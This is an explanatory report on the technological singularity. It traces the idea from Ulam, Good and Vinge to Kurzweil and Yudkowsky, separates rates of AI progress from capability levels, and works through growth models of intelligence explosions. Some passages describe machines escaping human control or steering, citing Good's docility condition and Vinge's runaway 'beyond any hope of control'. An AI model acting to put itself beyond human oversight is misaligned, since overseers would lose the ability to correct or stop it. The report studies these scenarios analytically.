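# The technological singularity as a forecast about the rate of AI progress

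## What is the technological singularity, and where does the idea come from?

The technological singularity is a possible moment when technological progress, building on its own results, becomes too fast for people to predict or steer. Artificial intelligence (AI) is central to most versions of the idea. Machines that could do engineers' work would help build better machines, which would do the same work faster or better, and so on.

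The technological singularity is a forecast about how fast things change. People often confuse it with artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence, which describe what a machine can do. AGI is AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work, though definitions differ on how wide the range must be and which people set the standard. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best people in nearly all mental work. A world with either kind of machine might or might not go through a singularity.

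### Two senses of the word

In mathematics, a singularity is roughly a point where a function has no finite value. The function 1/x equals 10 when x is 0.1 and 1,000 when x is 0.001. It grows without limit as x shrinks towards zero, and at zero it has no value. If x is the time left before some date, 1/x describes a quantity that grows without limit as the date approaches. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations give an infinite density. According to SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity*, the equation stops giving physically meaningful results at such a point. Physicists mostly take the infinity as a sign that the theory fails there, not as a quantity anyone could measure.

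The other sense is a metaphor for a break in history, after which the old rules no longer hold. The inventor Ray Kurzweil says in *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) that he uses the word this way. He does not expect rates of change to become infinite. He chose the metaphor because people could not comprehend such a radical shift with their present intelligence.

Either sense can apply without the other. A formula that reaches infinity in a given year may be wrong, in which case history continues without a break. History may also break without any quantity becoming infinite.

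### The founding statements

The word "singularity" came into discussions of technology through a memorial article about John von Neumann, a Hungarian-American mathematician and pioneer of computing who died in 1957. In *John von Neumann*, his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about how technology kept advancing faster and changing the way people live. Ulam wrote that this made it look as if humanity were nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form.

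That sentence is the only record of the remark, and it is Ulam's paraphrase of a conversation. It contains no date, no cause for the acceleration and no mention of intelligent machines, although Ulam describes von Neumann's work on computers and automata elsewhere in the same article. The remark is about change so fast that the existing way of life could not continue. "Essential singularity" is also a mathematical term for a point near which a function neither settles on a value nor climbs steadily to infinity. It is unknown whether either man meant it in that strict sense.

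Seven years later the statistician I. J. Good proposed a cause. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that would far outdo even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he expected ultraintelligent machines to design all the later ones, and rapid progress, which he called an "intelligence explosion", to follow. He thought that the first such machine would probably contain vast artificial neural circuitry, and that human survival depended on building it early. It would be the last invention people need make, he wrote, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Some reprints of the passage, including the one at organism.earth, leave out this condition.

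The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge applied Ulam's term "singularity" to the arrival of machines like the one Good had described. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity". In that piece, he argued that once people create intelligences greater than their own, society will pass through a transition that he compared to the knotted space-time at the centre of a black hole.

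Vinge (1993) gave a fuller statement ten years later in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a symposium that a NASA research centre co-sponsored. He thought that von Neumann, whom he quoted through Ulam, had still been thinking of normal progress. He also quoted Good, who he thought had foreseen the runaway growth of machine intelligence but had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would not be anybody's tool. Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the singularity, and thought that without it there would only be a glut of technical riches. He did not insist that it come from AI alone. Computers might "wake up", large networks might do so together with their users, people might join themselves closely to computers, or biologists might improve the human brain. Progress would then become much faster, and could include the creation of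 still more intelligent entities in still less time. He called this a singularity because "our models must be discarded" at that point.

The essay therefore presents machine ability as the cause, speed as the result, and the limits of foresight as the reason for the name. In a later interview that Elon University quotes, Vinge explained the name by saying that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point". In a 1998 debate on the Extropians email list, a forum for enthusiasts of radical technology, he left out speed and weakened the claim about foresight. He now claimed only that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of a few more years of technical progress, and that the progress that followed would be "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

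The economist Robin Hanson tried to centre the debate on Vinge's concept, but gave up in some exasperation. He replied on the Extropians email list that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean just that "big changes will come when we get superhumans", and that Vinge's dramatic opinions about how soon and how fast were not part of the concept. That reading seems fair, since in the same exchange Vinge allowed for either a sudden passage to superhuman intelligence (a "hard takeoff") or a gradual one (a "soft takeoff"). His singularity is about ability and foresight, though he also expected it to happen fast.

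### Kurzweil and exponential growth

Kurzweil (2005) returned the focus to speed. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, he defined the singularity as a future period in which technological change is so rapid, and its impact so deep, that it transforms human life irreversibly. He based the forecast on what he calls the law of accelerating returns. In his 2024 version of the law, information technologies become exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next stage easier to design.

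A quantity grows exponentially when the time it takes to double stays constant. Kurzweil's *The Six Epochs* illustrates this with a lake where the number of lily pads doubles every few days. The owner sees pads on less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. Seven doublings later, there are 128 times as many pads, and they cover the lake. The doubling time was the same in the last week as in the first. Kurzweil also reports that a dollar, adjusted for inflation, bought about 11,200 times as much computing power when he wrote the later book as it had in 2005. That is between thirteen and fourteen doublings, or roughly one every sixteen months.

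He also made a bolder claim, that the rate of progress itself doubles every decade. If so, the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. This claim is much harder to check than one about the price of computing, because there is no agreed unit for measuring progress.

An exponential curve keeps getting steeper but has a finite value on every date, so it contains no singularity in the mathematical sense. Kurzweil accepts this. He wrote in 2005 that the growth rates will "still be finite" but so extreme that the changes will appear to rupture history. He is less careful with von Neumann. *The Six Epochs* presents Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words and as a claim that human progress is exponential. Ulam wrote only that progress was accelerating, which is true of many kinds of growth, including some that reach infinity at a finite date.

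In the questions and answers that accompany Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, machines that match and then pass human intelligence are "just the precursor" to the singularity. It arrives when such machines redesign themselves so quickly that "unenhanced human intelligence" cannot follow. The word "unenhanced" matters because Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines. In the 2024 book, he writes that people will enhance their own minds quickly enough to adapt. He applies the limit on foresight to people as they are now, but thinks that even they can reason usefully about what happens after the singularity, much as physicists reason about black holes without having visited one.

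### Three schools

By 2007 these lines of thought had become thoroughly mixed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, separated them into three schools in a 2007 essay for its blog. He described each school as having a moderate core claim and a stronger claim that some of its members also make.

The school of accelerating change, to which he assigned Kurzweil, holds that technological advances speed up later ones, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming. Its strong claim is that this change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can predict with fair precision when a given technology will arrive.

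Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, because light from beyond that boundary never reaches an outside observer. It holds that all technology so far has come from human brains, and that minds better than human ones would create a different kind of future. In the strong version of this claim, nobody can predict such a future at all. For example, to know where IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue.

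The third school, the intelligence explosion, descends from Good, and Yudkowsky counted himself in it. If intelligence produces technology, and technology can improve intelligence, the two form a feedback loop. In AI, this loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, whether or not human researchers still take part. An intelligence explosion is very fast AI progress driven by this process. The strong claim is that each improvement sets off, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, until the process reaches superintelligence.

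Yudkowsky called the three schools logically distinct, and simple cases support him. If computing kept getting cheaper at a steady exponential rate for another fifty years but no machine became smarter than a person, change would accelerate without an event horizon or an intelligence explosion. If someone built a single superhuman machine after a century of slowing progress, and it could not improve its own design, people might be unable to predict what it would do even though nothing had accelerated. An intelligence explosion could begin in a stagnant field once a system crossed some threshold, and an observer who knew the system's goal might still predict the outcome in broad terms.

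Yudkowsky thinks the core claims support one another, but the strong claims tend to contradict one another. His example is a forecaster who describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the long-running trend towards more transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. Predicting anything at all about that year contradicts the strong event horizon. Assuming that the trend continues contradicts the strong intelligence explosion, in which progress departs from the old trend once faster minds do the research.

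Yudkowsky's logic is stronger than his account of the term's history. He credits Vinge with coining "singularity" and treats the event horizon as its original meaning, but Ulam had used the word in print 25 years before Vinge did, to mean something closer to accelerating change.

### A working definition

AISafety.info, a site that explains AI safety to newcomers, notes that writers have used "singularity" inconsistently and that researchers on AI alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, no longer use the word much. Heads of companies do still use it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that "we are now in the singularity" but denied that there would be any single tipping point. Nobody can check such a claim without first defining the word.

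In the rest of this report, the technological singularity means a possible moment when progress reinforces itself and humans can no longer predict it or steer it. An event has to meet all three conditions to count.

- **Self-reinforcement.** The results of progress raise the rate of further progress. Better AI that speeds up AI research would qualify. Faster research that comes only from larger budgets would not, unless the research itself had earned the money.
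- **Loss of prediction.** People can no longer foresee the course of technology well enough, or far enough ahead, to plan for it.
- **Loss of steering.** People can no longer slow the process, stop it or turn it in another direction.

The first part comes from Good and Kurzweil, and the second mainly from Vinge. The third goes back to Good's condition that the machine be docile and to Vinge's description of a runaway "beyond any hope of control". Everyday examples show that the parts are separate. Compound interest reinforces itself, yet a saver can calculate the balance years ahead and can close the account. Astronomers can predict the tides accurately but cannot control them. A driver in thick fog cannot see the road ahead but can still brake.

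The definition omits several elements of the founding texts. It does not require any quantity to become infinite or people to merge with machines, and it leaves open whether the result would be good or bad. The "moment" could last a few years, which is short on the scale of history. The definition also does not specify a level of ability that machines must reach, so the arrival of AGI, or even of superintelligence, would not by itself meet it.

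## How does a claim about the rate of progress differ from one about a capability level?

A capability level is what an AI system can do at a given time, judged against a stated standard. The rate of progress is how much a stated measure of capability changes per unit of time, and acceleration is a rise in that rate. These are separate quantities, just as a driver who has covered 200 kilometres may now be travelling fast or slowly, and one travelling at 90 kilometres an hour may be speeding up or slowing down.

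### What each claim needs as evidence

One measurement can establish a capability level, but a rate requires two measurements on the same scale at different dates, and acceleration requires at least three. Suppose the best AI systems score 40, 50 and 65 points on a test in three successive years. The level is now 65 points, and the rate has risen from 10 points a year to 15. The speed-up factor, which is the present rate of progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period, is therefore 1.5.

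Measurement errors grow when scores are used to calculate yearly gains, and grow again when those gains are compared. If each score may be wrong by 2 points in either direction, the gain in a given year may be wrong by 4, because it is the difference between two scores. The change in the yearly gain is the third score, minus twice the second, plus the first, so it may be wrong by 8. An apparent rise of 5 points in the yearly gain could therefore be anything from a rise of 13 to a fall of 3, so knowing each score to within 2 points would not be enough to tell whether progress was speeding up or slowing down. Longer series of measurements reduce the problem, but news that a model has set a record is often evidence only about a capability level.

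### Definitions of AGI

Current definitions of AGI all set a capability level, though not the same one. Google DeepMind's "Levels of AGI" framework, presented in 2023, grades how well a system performs separately from how general it is, meaning the range of tasks it can do. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) lists the thresholds for general systems: a "Competent" system performs at the 50th percentile of skilled adults across most tasks, an "Expert" at the 90th, and a "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, counts as a narrow Virtuoso.

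A claim about a capability level depends heavily on the comparison group. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow AGI, uses "AGI" for median human performance on most cognitive tasks and equates this with the "Competent" level. But that level refers to the median skilled adult, who can be far better at a task than the median adult. Most people cannot translate a contract from Finnish into Korean at all, so a system with a rough command of both languages would do better than the median adult but worse than the median professional translator.

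*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence, and tested AI systems on the kinds of mental tests that psychologists give to people. The result is an "AGI Score" between 0 and 100 percent. Only 100 percent counts as AGI, so strength in one area cannot make up for a gap in another. They scored GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025. Two scores are enough to calculate an average rate over those two years, but not to show whether progress was faster in the second year than in the first.

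Neither approach has settled how to measure the level. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), which compares ways of judging claims about AGI, credits the DeepMind framework with making generality explicit but finds that it has no fixed procedure for later changes to the levels or the choice of tests. Google DeepMind's own *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) finds that existing tests do not cover the full range of human cognition and lack robust comparisons with people, and it proposes a new list of abilities that an AGI should match.

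The human standard can also change, because people with better tools can do more. Genewein and colleagues point out that people could in principle match a superintelligence at any task by building one and asking it, so they fix the standard at the technology of 2010. By their definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on one problem for ten years with that technology, and it would finish perhaps ten times sooner. That speed is part of one system's capability level, and it doesn't measure how fast AI systems are improving from year to year.

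### What Legg and Hassabis forecast

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind and one of the first people to use the term AGI, describes a scale that runs from minimal AGI through full AGI to superintelligence, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Minimal AGI is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI covers the whole range of human cognition, including exceptional achievements such as new scientific theories and symphonies. In September 2026, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance of arriving by 2028, according to the Chinese technology site 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026).

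After OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the company's president, Greg Brockman, declared that the AGI era had begun. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived and cited Astra as evidence. But 凤凰网科技 reports that Legg doubted whether Astra met even OpenAI's own definition of AGI, which requires a system to do most economically valuable cognitive work. In the same interview, he described the pace of AI progress as very, very fast. These views are consistent because a system can improve quickly and still fall short of a given standard.

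Legg's colleague and co-founder Demis Hassabis said in October 2026 that he expected AGI within two to three years. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", which almost no human could pass. Developers would train a system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

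Hassabis's AGI therefore resembles Legg's full AGI more than his minimal AGI, even though both men mention dates around 2028. Legg told his interviewer that full AGI would come three to six years after minimal AGI. If minimal AGI arrives in 2028, full AGI would arrive between 2031 and 2034, well after Hassabis's window of late 2028 to late 2029.

In June, Hassabis had predicted artificial general intelligence in three to five years, according to the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). Between June and October, the early end of his forecast moved about eight months earlier and the late end about twenty. This does not show that AI progress accelerated, because a forecaster may also bring a date forward when the goal looks closer than it used to, even if the pace has not changed.

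In the June conversation, Hassabis also made a claim about a rate. 澎湃新闻 reports him as saying that AI would have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution at ten times the speed, which would mean a century of change in a decade. That is a tenfold speed-up, but ten times as much change in a tenth of the time would be a hundredfold speed-up. Either way, he could be right about AGI and wrong about the pace of what follows, or the reverse.

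### Four combinations

If AI improved by the same amount each year on some agreed scale until it matched people in nearly all mental work, AGI would arrive without any acceleration. Anyone who trusted the trend could predict the date years ahead. Genewein and colleagues allow that AGI might be what Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor call a "normal technology". Its effects would be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and would come slowly enough for societies to adapt.

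Acceleration could also happen while AI is still below human level in most work. AI systems might speed up AI progress, for example by writing research code or producing training data, yet be unable to run a classroom or negotiate a lease. They would fall short of the "Competent" level, which requires a system to match the median skilled adult across most tasks, so a forecaster who watched only for AGI would miss the acceleration.

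If both happen, either the acceleration or the capability level may come first. In Good's account, machines surpass people and then take over the design of further machines, so reaching the level sets off the acceleration. But faster research could also be what brings AI to human level, in which case the acceleration would be well under way before anyone declared that AGI had arrived. Genewein and colleagues think that if progress keeps accelerating, a series of transformative changes may be a better picture than a single great step when AGI appears.

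Neither may happen if AI reaches the limits of current methods by the end of the decade. Genewein and colleagues take this possibility seriously but still expect large effects, because using AI's existing abilities would keep getting cheaper. They estimate that better hardware and more efficient software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI workload at least fourfold each year. At that rate, a workload that costs $1 billion today would cost about $244,000 after six years and about $950 after ten. Many jobs could change a great deal even if the best system gained no new abilities.

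### Speed explosions and intelligence explosions

The distinction between rate and level also applies within the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which more intelligent machines design still more intelligent ones, from a speed explosion, in which faster machines design still faster ones.

Suppose a machine needs two years to design a successor that runs twice as fast but is otherwise identical. The successor does the same design work in one year, the next machine in six months, and so on. If nothing slowed this process, an endless series of machines would fit into four years. Yet the original machine, given enough time, could solve any problem that the later ones could. Now suppose instead that every machine takes exactly a year to design its successor, which is more intelligent but no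 quicker at design. After twenty years, the latest machine might far surpass the first, even though new generations would still arrive a year apart.

Chalmers took the "core sense" of "singularity" to be an intelligence explosion through the process that Good described. This could happen without a speed explosion and without anything going to infinity. His later paper, *The Singularity: A Reply*, added pace by defining a singularity as a rapid increase in intelligence to superintelligence, as each generation of intelligent systems creates more intelligent ones. This definition combines a rate, a level and a mechanism, and each needs its own evidence. A climb to superintelligence that took three centuries would reach the level, perhaps by the same mechanism, but would hardly be rapid.

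### Why the rate depends on the scale

If each yearly generation of machines scores 10 percent higher than the last, the gain in points grows every year while the percentage gain stays the same. Whether the machines' progress is accelerating therefore depends on how one measures intelligence. Real measurements of AI have the same ambiguity.

Suppose the longest task AI can complete takes a skilled person 1 hour at first, then 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours at equal intervals. The research organisation METR measures AI progress on a scale of this kind. Suppose also that a fixed test has 100 tasks, of which 5 take a skilled person an hour or less, 15 take between one and two hours, 30 between two and four, 30 between four and eight, 15 between eight and sixteen, and 5 take longer. The AI passes every task up to its limit and fails the rest.

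| Intervals since the start | Longest task, in hours | Doublings since the start | Tasks passed, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 20 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 50 |
| 3 | 8 | 3 | 80 |
| 4 | 16 | 4 | 95 |

Measured in hours, the gains are 1, 2, 4 and 8, so progress accelerates throughout. Measured in doublings, the gain is always 1, so the graph is a straight line. On the test, the gains are 15, 30, 30 and 15, so the graph is an S-curve that steepens and then flattens. Between the last two intervals, the pace of progress doubled in hours, stayed the same in doublings and halved on the test, and all three descriptions of the same machines are correct.

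The general rule is short. Let A be capability on one scale, and let f(A) be the same capability on another scale that ranks systems in the same order. Progress on the new scale then runs at a rate of f′(A) × dA/dt, where dA/dt is the old rate and f′(A) converts small steps on the old scale into steps on the new one. The acceleration on the new scale is

f″(A) × (dA/dt)² + f′(A) × d²A/dt².

The last term is the acceleration on the old scale, converted to the new scale. The first term arises only because the new scale is curved relative to the old one, as measured by f″(A), and it can be large enough to cancel or reverse the old acceleration. If the new scale counts doublings, the two terms cancel exactly for exponential growth.

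Genewein and colleagues try to turn a trend in computing into a forecast of ability. They multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for spending on hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", the computing power available after allowing for better software. Ten years of this would multiply effective compute by 10 billion. Ability would also grow tenfold a year if it were proportional to effective compute, but it would rise by only one equal step a year if each step required ten times as much effective compute as the last. They consider either outcome possible, as well as anything in between.

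They lean towards the faster end for recent years, because an international scientific report on AI safety found that performance on many tests was accelerating, with systems reaching the top of the scale. This is weak evidence, because the scores in the table also accelerate at first, even though the underlying doublings are perfectly regular. The scores accelerate only because most of the tasks are of medium length.

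Some scales are still better than others for a given purpose. An employer who pays by the hour has a reason to count hours, and a researcher who finds that every doubling takes about the same effort has a reason to count doublings. But capability has no natural unit like the metre, so any claim that it is accelerating has to specify the scale.

### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale used to measure intelligence cannot change the dates on which systems reached a milestone. People who measure intelligence differently can therefore still agree on the calendar time between two named milestones. For example, observers could check Legg's forecast of three to six years between minimal and full AGI without any numerical scale, provided they first agreed on what would count as each.

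A trend in such gaps is less reliable, because it depends on which milestones are chosen. If the intervals in the table are a year long and growth is smooth, AI takes 12 months to go from 4-hour tasks to 8-hour tasks, about 7 months to go from 8 to 12, and about 5 months to go from 12 to 16. These gaps shrink, but if the milestones are 4, 8 and 16 hours, both gaps are 12 months. Forecasters who name their milestones in advance at least cannot pick the set that suits the result.

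Comparing how long the same progress takes with and without AI avoids the difficulty. Suppose researchers who use AI get from one milestone to the next in a year, and would have needed three years without it. Their work went three times as fast on every scale, because the start and end points are the same in both cases. But the case without AI never happened, so someone has to estimate how long it would have taken.

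### Loose use of the word

Genewein and colleagues write in a footnote that only hyperbolic growth leads to an "actual singularity". In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises as the quantity grows, so the formula reaches infinity at a finite date. They add that people now commonly use "singularity" for the outcome of any rapid AI take-off, even when the growth behind it has no such date. In the main text, they call sustained hyperbolic growth a strong assumption, since friction and limits in natural systems usually slow growth long before it gets near infinity.

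They do not object to the looser use, and they do something like it themselves when they write that the possibility of hyperbolic growth led Kurzweil to devote two books to the singularity, since Kurzweil expects growth rates to stay finite. The looser use also mixes a rate with a level, because people usually expect a take-off to result in superintelligence. An executive who announces that the singularity has begun could mean that AI has become very capable, that its progress has sped up, or that its growth has become hyperbolic. A record score on a difficult test would support only the claim about capability.

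## Which kinds of growth lead to a singularity?

A growth formula reaches infinity at a finite date only if the growth rate itself rises fast enough as the quantity grows. Exponential growth never does, because its growth rate is constant. An exponential curve has the same shape everywhere, so redrawing the graph with a taller vertical scale moves the apparent bend to a later date. Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that technological change was reaching the "knee of the curve", the stage at which people begin to notice an exponential trend, but the date of that knee depends on the scale of the graph. A hyperbolic curve does reach infinity at a particular date, as a short equation shows.

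### The growth equation

Many models in which AI improves AI come down to the equation

dA/dt = cA^(1+ε).

Here A is software quality, roughly the amount of useful AI work that developers can get from a fixed amount of computing power, and dA/dt is the rate at which A rises. The constant c sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent ε (epsilon) determines how strongly progress speeds up further progress. Dividing both sides by A gives the proportional growth rate, cA^ε, which works like an interest rate. As A increases, this rate rises if ε is above 0, stays at c if ε is 0, and falls if ε is below 0.

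Each time A doubles, the growth rate changes by a factor of 2^ε, so the next doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the last.

| ε | Shape of growth | Length of each doubling, compared with the last |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | straight line | 2 times as long |
| −0.5 | quadratic, like the distance a dropped stone falls | 1.41 times as long |
| 0 | exponential | the same |
| 0.39 | hyperbolic | 0.76 times as long |
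| 1 | hyperbolic | half as long |

Reaching infinity takes infinitely many doublings. If each doubling takes at least as long as the last, the total time is infinite. But if each takes half as long as the last, as each design does in Chalmers's speed explosion, the total is only twice the time of the first. Any constant ratio below 1 gives a finite total, so every ε above 0 produces a blow-up, a date at which the formula reaches infinity.

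To find the date, rearrange the equation as dt = dA/(cA^(1+ε)), which is the time A needs for a tiny step upwards, and add up the steps from the starting value A₀ to infinity. The total is

T* = 1/(εcA₀^ε).

The initial growth rate is cA₀^ε, so T* is 1 divided by ε times that rate. Before T*, A(t) = A₀(1 − t/T*)^(−1/ε). As t approaches T*, the bracket shrinks to zero, and because its exponent is negative, A(t) grows without limit.

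### A worked example

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) works through a case with ε = 0.39. The paper mainly studies how much the date of the singularity would vary if improvements arrived at random, but it begins with the smooth equation. The value 0.39 comes from the central estimates in GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (Alan Chan and 21 colleagues, 2026). Li and colleagues use this value only as an illustration and say their dates are not forecasts.

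If the initial growth rate is one doubling per 4.5 months, which is 0.154 per month (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 4.5), the blow-up date is 1/(0.39 × 0.154), or 16.65 months after the start. The first doubling takes 3.94 months instead of 4.5 because growth speeds up before the doubling is complete. The second takes about 3.0 months, the third 2.3 and the fourth 1.75.

The table compares this with an exponential that starts at the same growth rate and keeps that rate constant. Both columns show A as a multiple of its starting value.

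| Months | Exponential | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.39 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.59 | 1.66 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 26 |
| 15 | 10 | 377 |
| 16 | 12 | about 4,100 |

After three months the two models differ by about 5 percent, which a modest error in measuring A could hide. After a year they differ by a factor of four. Almost all of the hyperbolic model's growth happens at the very end. It passes a thousand times its starting value about 34 days before the blow-up, a million times just over two days before, and a billion times less than four hours before.

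The result depends on what "a doubling time of 4.5 months" means. If A takes 4.5 months to double for the first time, the blow-up comes after 19 months instead. Chan and his colleagues counted this way, according to Li and colleagues, and found that nine doublings would take about 17 months.

The value of ε matters much more. With the same initial growth rate, the model blows up after 65 months if ε = 0.1, after 54 years if ε = 0.01, and never if ε = −0.01. Yet the last two cases are almost impossible to tell apart over the first year. A grows to 6.5 times its starting value with ε = 0.01 and 6.2 times with ε = −0.01, compared with 6.3 times under exponential growth.

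### Faster than exponential, without a blow-up

In this equation, any growth that keeps outpacing every exponential also blows up. That is a special feature of raising A to a fixed power. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Toby Ord of Oxford University replaced the power with an arbitrary function, so that dA/dt = f(A). A small step dA then takes a time of dA/f(A), and the whole climb from A₀ to infinity takes

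T* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to infinity.

The model blows up if this integral is finite, provided that f(A) stays positive as A grows. Otherwise A would stop growing at the first level where f(A) was zero.

Ord's counterexample is dA/dt = A log A, where log is the natural logarithm. The proportional growth rate is log A, which rises without limit, so A eventually outgrows every exponential. But if y = log A, then dy/dt = (dA/dt)/A = y, so log A grows exponentially. Both log A and A are therefore finite at every point in time.

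A still becomes enormous. If it starts at 2, it is 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. After five it has 45 digits. But the time each doubling takes shrinks only roughly as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on. The sum of this series is infinite, unlike that of a series in which each term is half the last.

The roboticist Hans Moravec had found almost the same equation 23 years earlier in a short note, *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003). He first raised A to powers barely above 1 and still got a singularity, though it was "just far away". He then multiplied A by 1 + log A and got a double exponential with no singularity. When he squared the logarithmic factor, the singularity returned. According to Ord, Kurzweil preferred the version without a singularity because he could not see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge.

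Ord suggests that A log A might apply if A is the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity is proportional to log A, because they learn a little from one another's work. He admits that this case is narrow, since growth could easily fall below A log A if ideas also got harder to find or researchers duplicated one another's work.

The counterexample also limits what anyone can infer from a rising growth rate. Suppose a measure of AI, A, grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the month after. If the pattern continued, A would grow roughly as e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which is faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times. Whether a model blows up depends on f(A) at every level up to infinity, and observations cover only the levels reached so far. Someone who assumes a power law can calculate a date from those observations, but the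 date depends heavily on that assumption.

### Generation time

These equations treat feedback as continuous, as if each small improvement in AI immediately helped to produce the next. In practice, developers have to train a system, use it for research and then use the results to build its successor. Ord calls the time this cycle takes the generation time, and he thinks modellers have neglected it.

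If A starts at 1 and grows continuously at a rate of A² per year, which is the ε = 1 case, it becomes infinite after exactly one year. If A² is instead added in a single step each year, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth step, 3,263,442. This is faster than any exponential, but every value is finite. A would stay finite under any formula for the size of the steps, because a finite number of finite steps never adds up to infinity.

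A blow-up therefore requires infinitely many rounds in a finite time. Ord proves that a model of this kind blows up if and only if two conditions hold. First, the generation times must shrink fast enough that their sum is finite, which he calls the Zeno condition after Zeno's paradoxes about infinitely many steps. Second, A must eventually pass every finite level. The improvement per round can even shrink, as long as the total improvement grows without bound.

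Chalmers's machines, which double in speed with each generation, meet both conditions. If the first design still takes two years, but the second machine is twice as fast as the first, the third three times as fast as the first, and so on, then a thousand generations take about 15 years and a million take about 29. The total eventually exceeds any number of years. Speed also grows without limit in this case, but too slowly to become infinite in a finite time.

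Neither condition can make up for a failure of the other. In one of Ord's examples, each round multiplies A by 2^A, so A soon becomes enormous, but the generation time shrinks only as 1/n, where n is the number of the round, and the model doesn't blow up. In another, each round adds only 1/n to A, but the generation time shrinks slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, and the model does blow up.

For the same reason, a shrinking doubling time does not prove that growth will reach infinity in a finite time. In the series above, A goes from 42 to 1,806 in a single year, which is more than five doublings. The doubling time keeps falling towards zero, but each generation still takes a year, so A never reaches infinity.

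Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could fall to zero. Some loops are already short; an AI system might take seconds to rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it instructions and tools. But such changes affect only a small part of what makes a system good at research, and he expects their benefits to run out quickly unless the model itself also improves. Better training methods take months to develop and use, and a new way of making chips can take decades. If he is right that each of these loops has some minimum length, growth may be faster than exponential for a while but cannot keep following a hyperbola.

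### What a three-month delay does

Li and colleagues reached a similar result by adding a delay to their own equation. Their result depends on the two parts of ε, the labour exponent λ (lambda) and the difficulty exponent β (beta). The labour exponent is how strongly research output responds to more labour, and the difficulty exponent is how fast new ideas get harder to find. In the underlying model, research output is proportional to A^(1−β) × E^λ, where E is the amount of effective research labour. If AI does all the research, E is proportional to A, so output is proportional to A^(1+λ−β). This is the original equation with ε = λ − β, and the illustrative value of 0.39 comes from λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01.

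Li and colleagues use r for the returns ratio, λ/β, which is 1.386 here. Ord uses r for the whole exponent, 1 + λ − β, which is 1.39. These values are nearly equal only because β is close to 1. If λ were 0.6 and β were 0.3, the ratio would be 2 and Ord's exponent would be 1.3. Both are above 1 exactly when λ exceeds β, so they give the same threshold for a blow-up in the basic model, but they aren't interchangeable in formulas. From here on, r means the returns ratio.

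Suppose that an improvement takes a time D to reach the AI workforce, because developers have to train and deploy a new system first. Research labour then depends on the value of A at a time D earlier, while the difficulty of finding ideas depends on the current value of A. Li and colleagues prove that in this model any fixed delay above zero removes the blow-up, however large r is.

The proof uses B = A^β instead of A because the equation then simplifies to dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r, where C is a constant. If the delay is three months, the growth of B in the first three months depends only on values from before the start, which are finite, so B stays finite throughout that period. Its growth in the next three months depends only on values from the first three, so B stays finite then too, and the same reasoning applies to each later period. Every future date falls in one of these periods, so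 B, and therefore A, is never infinite.

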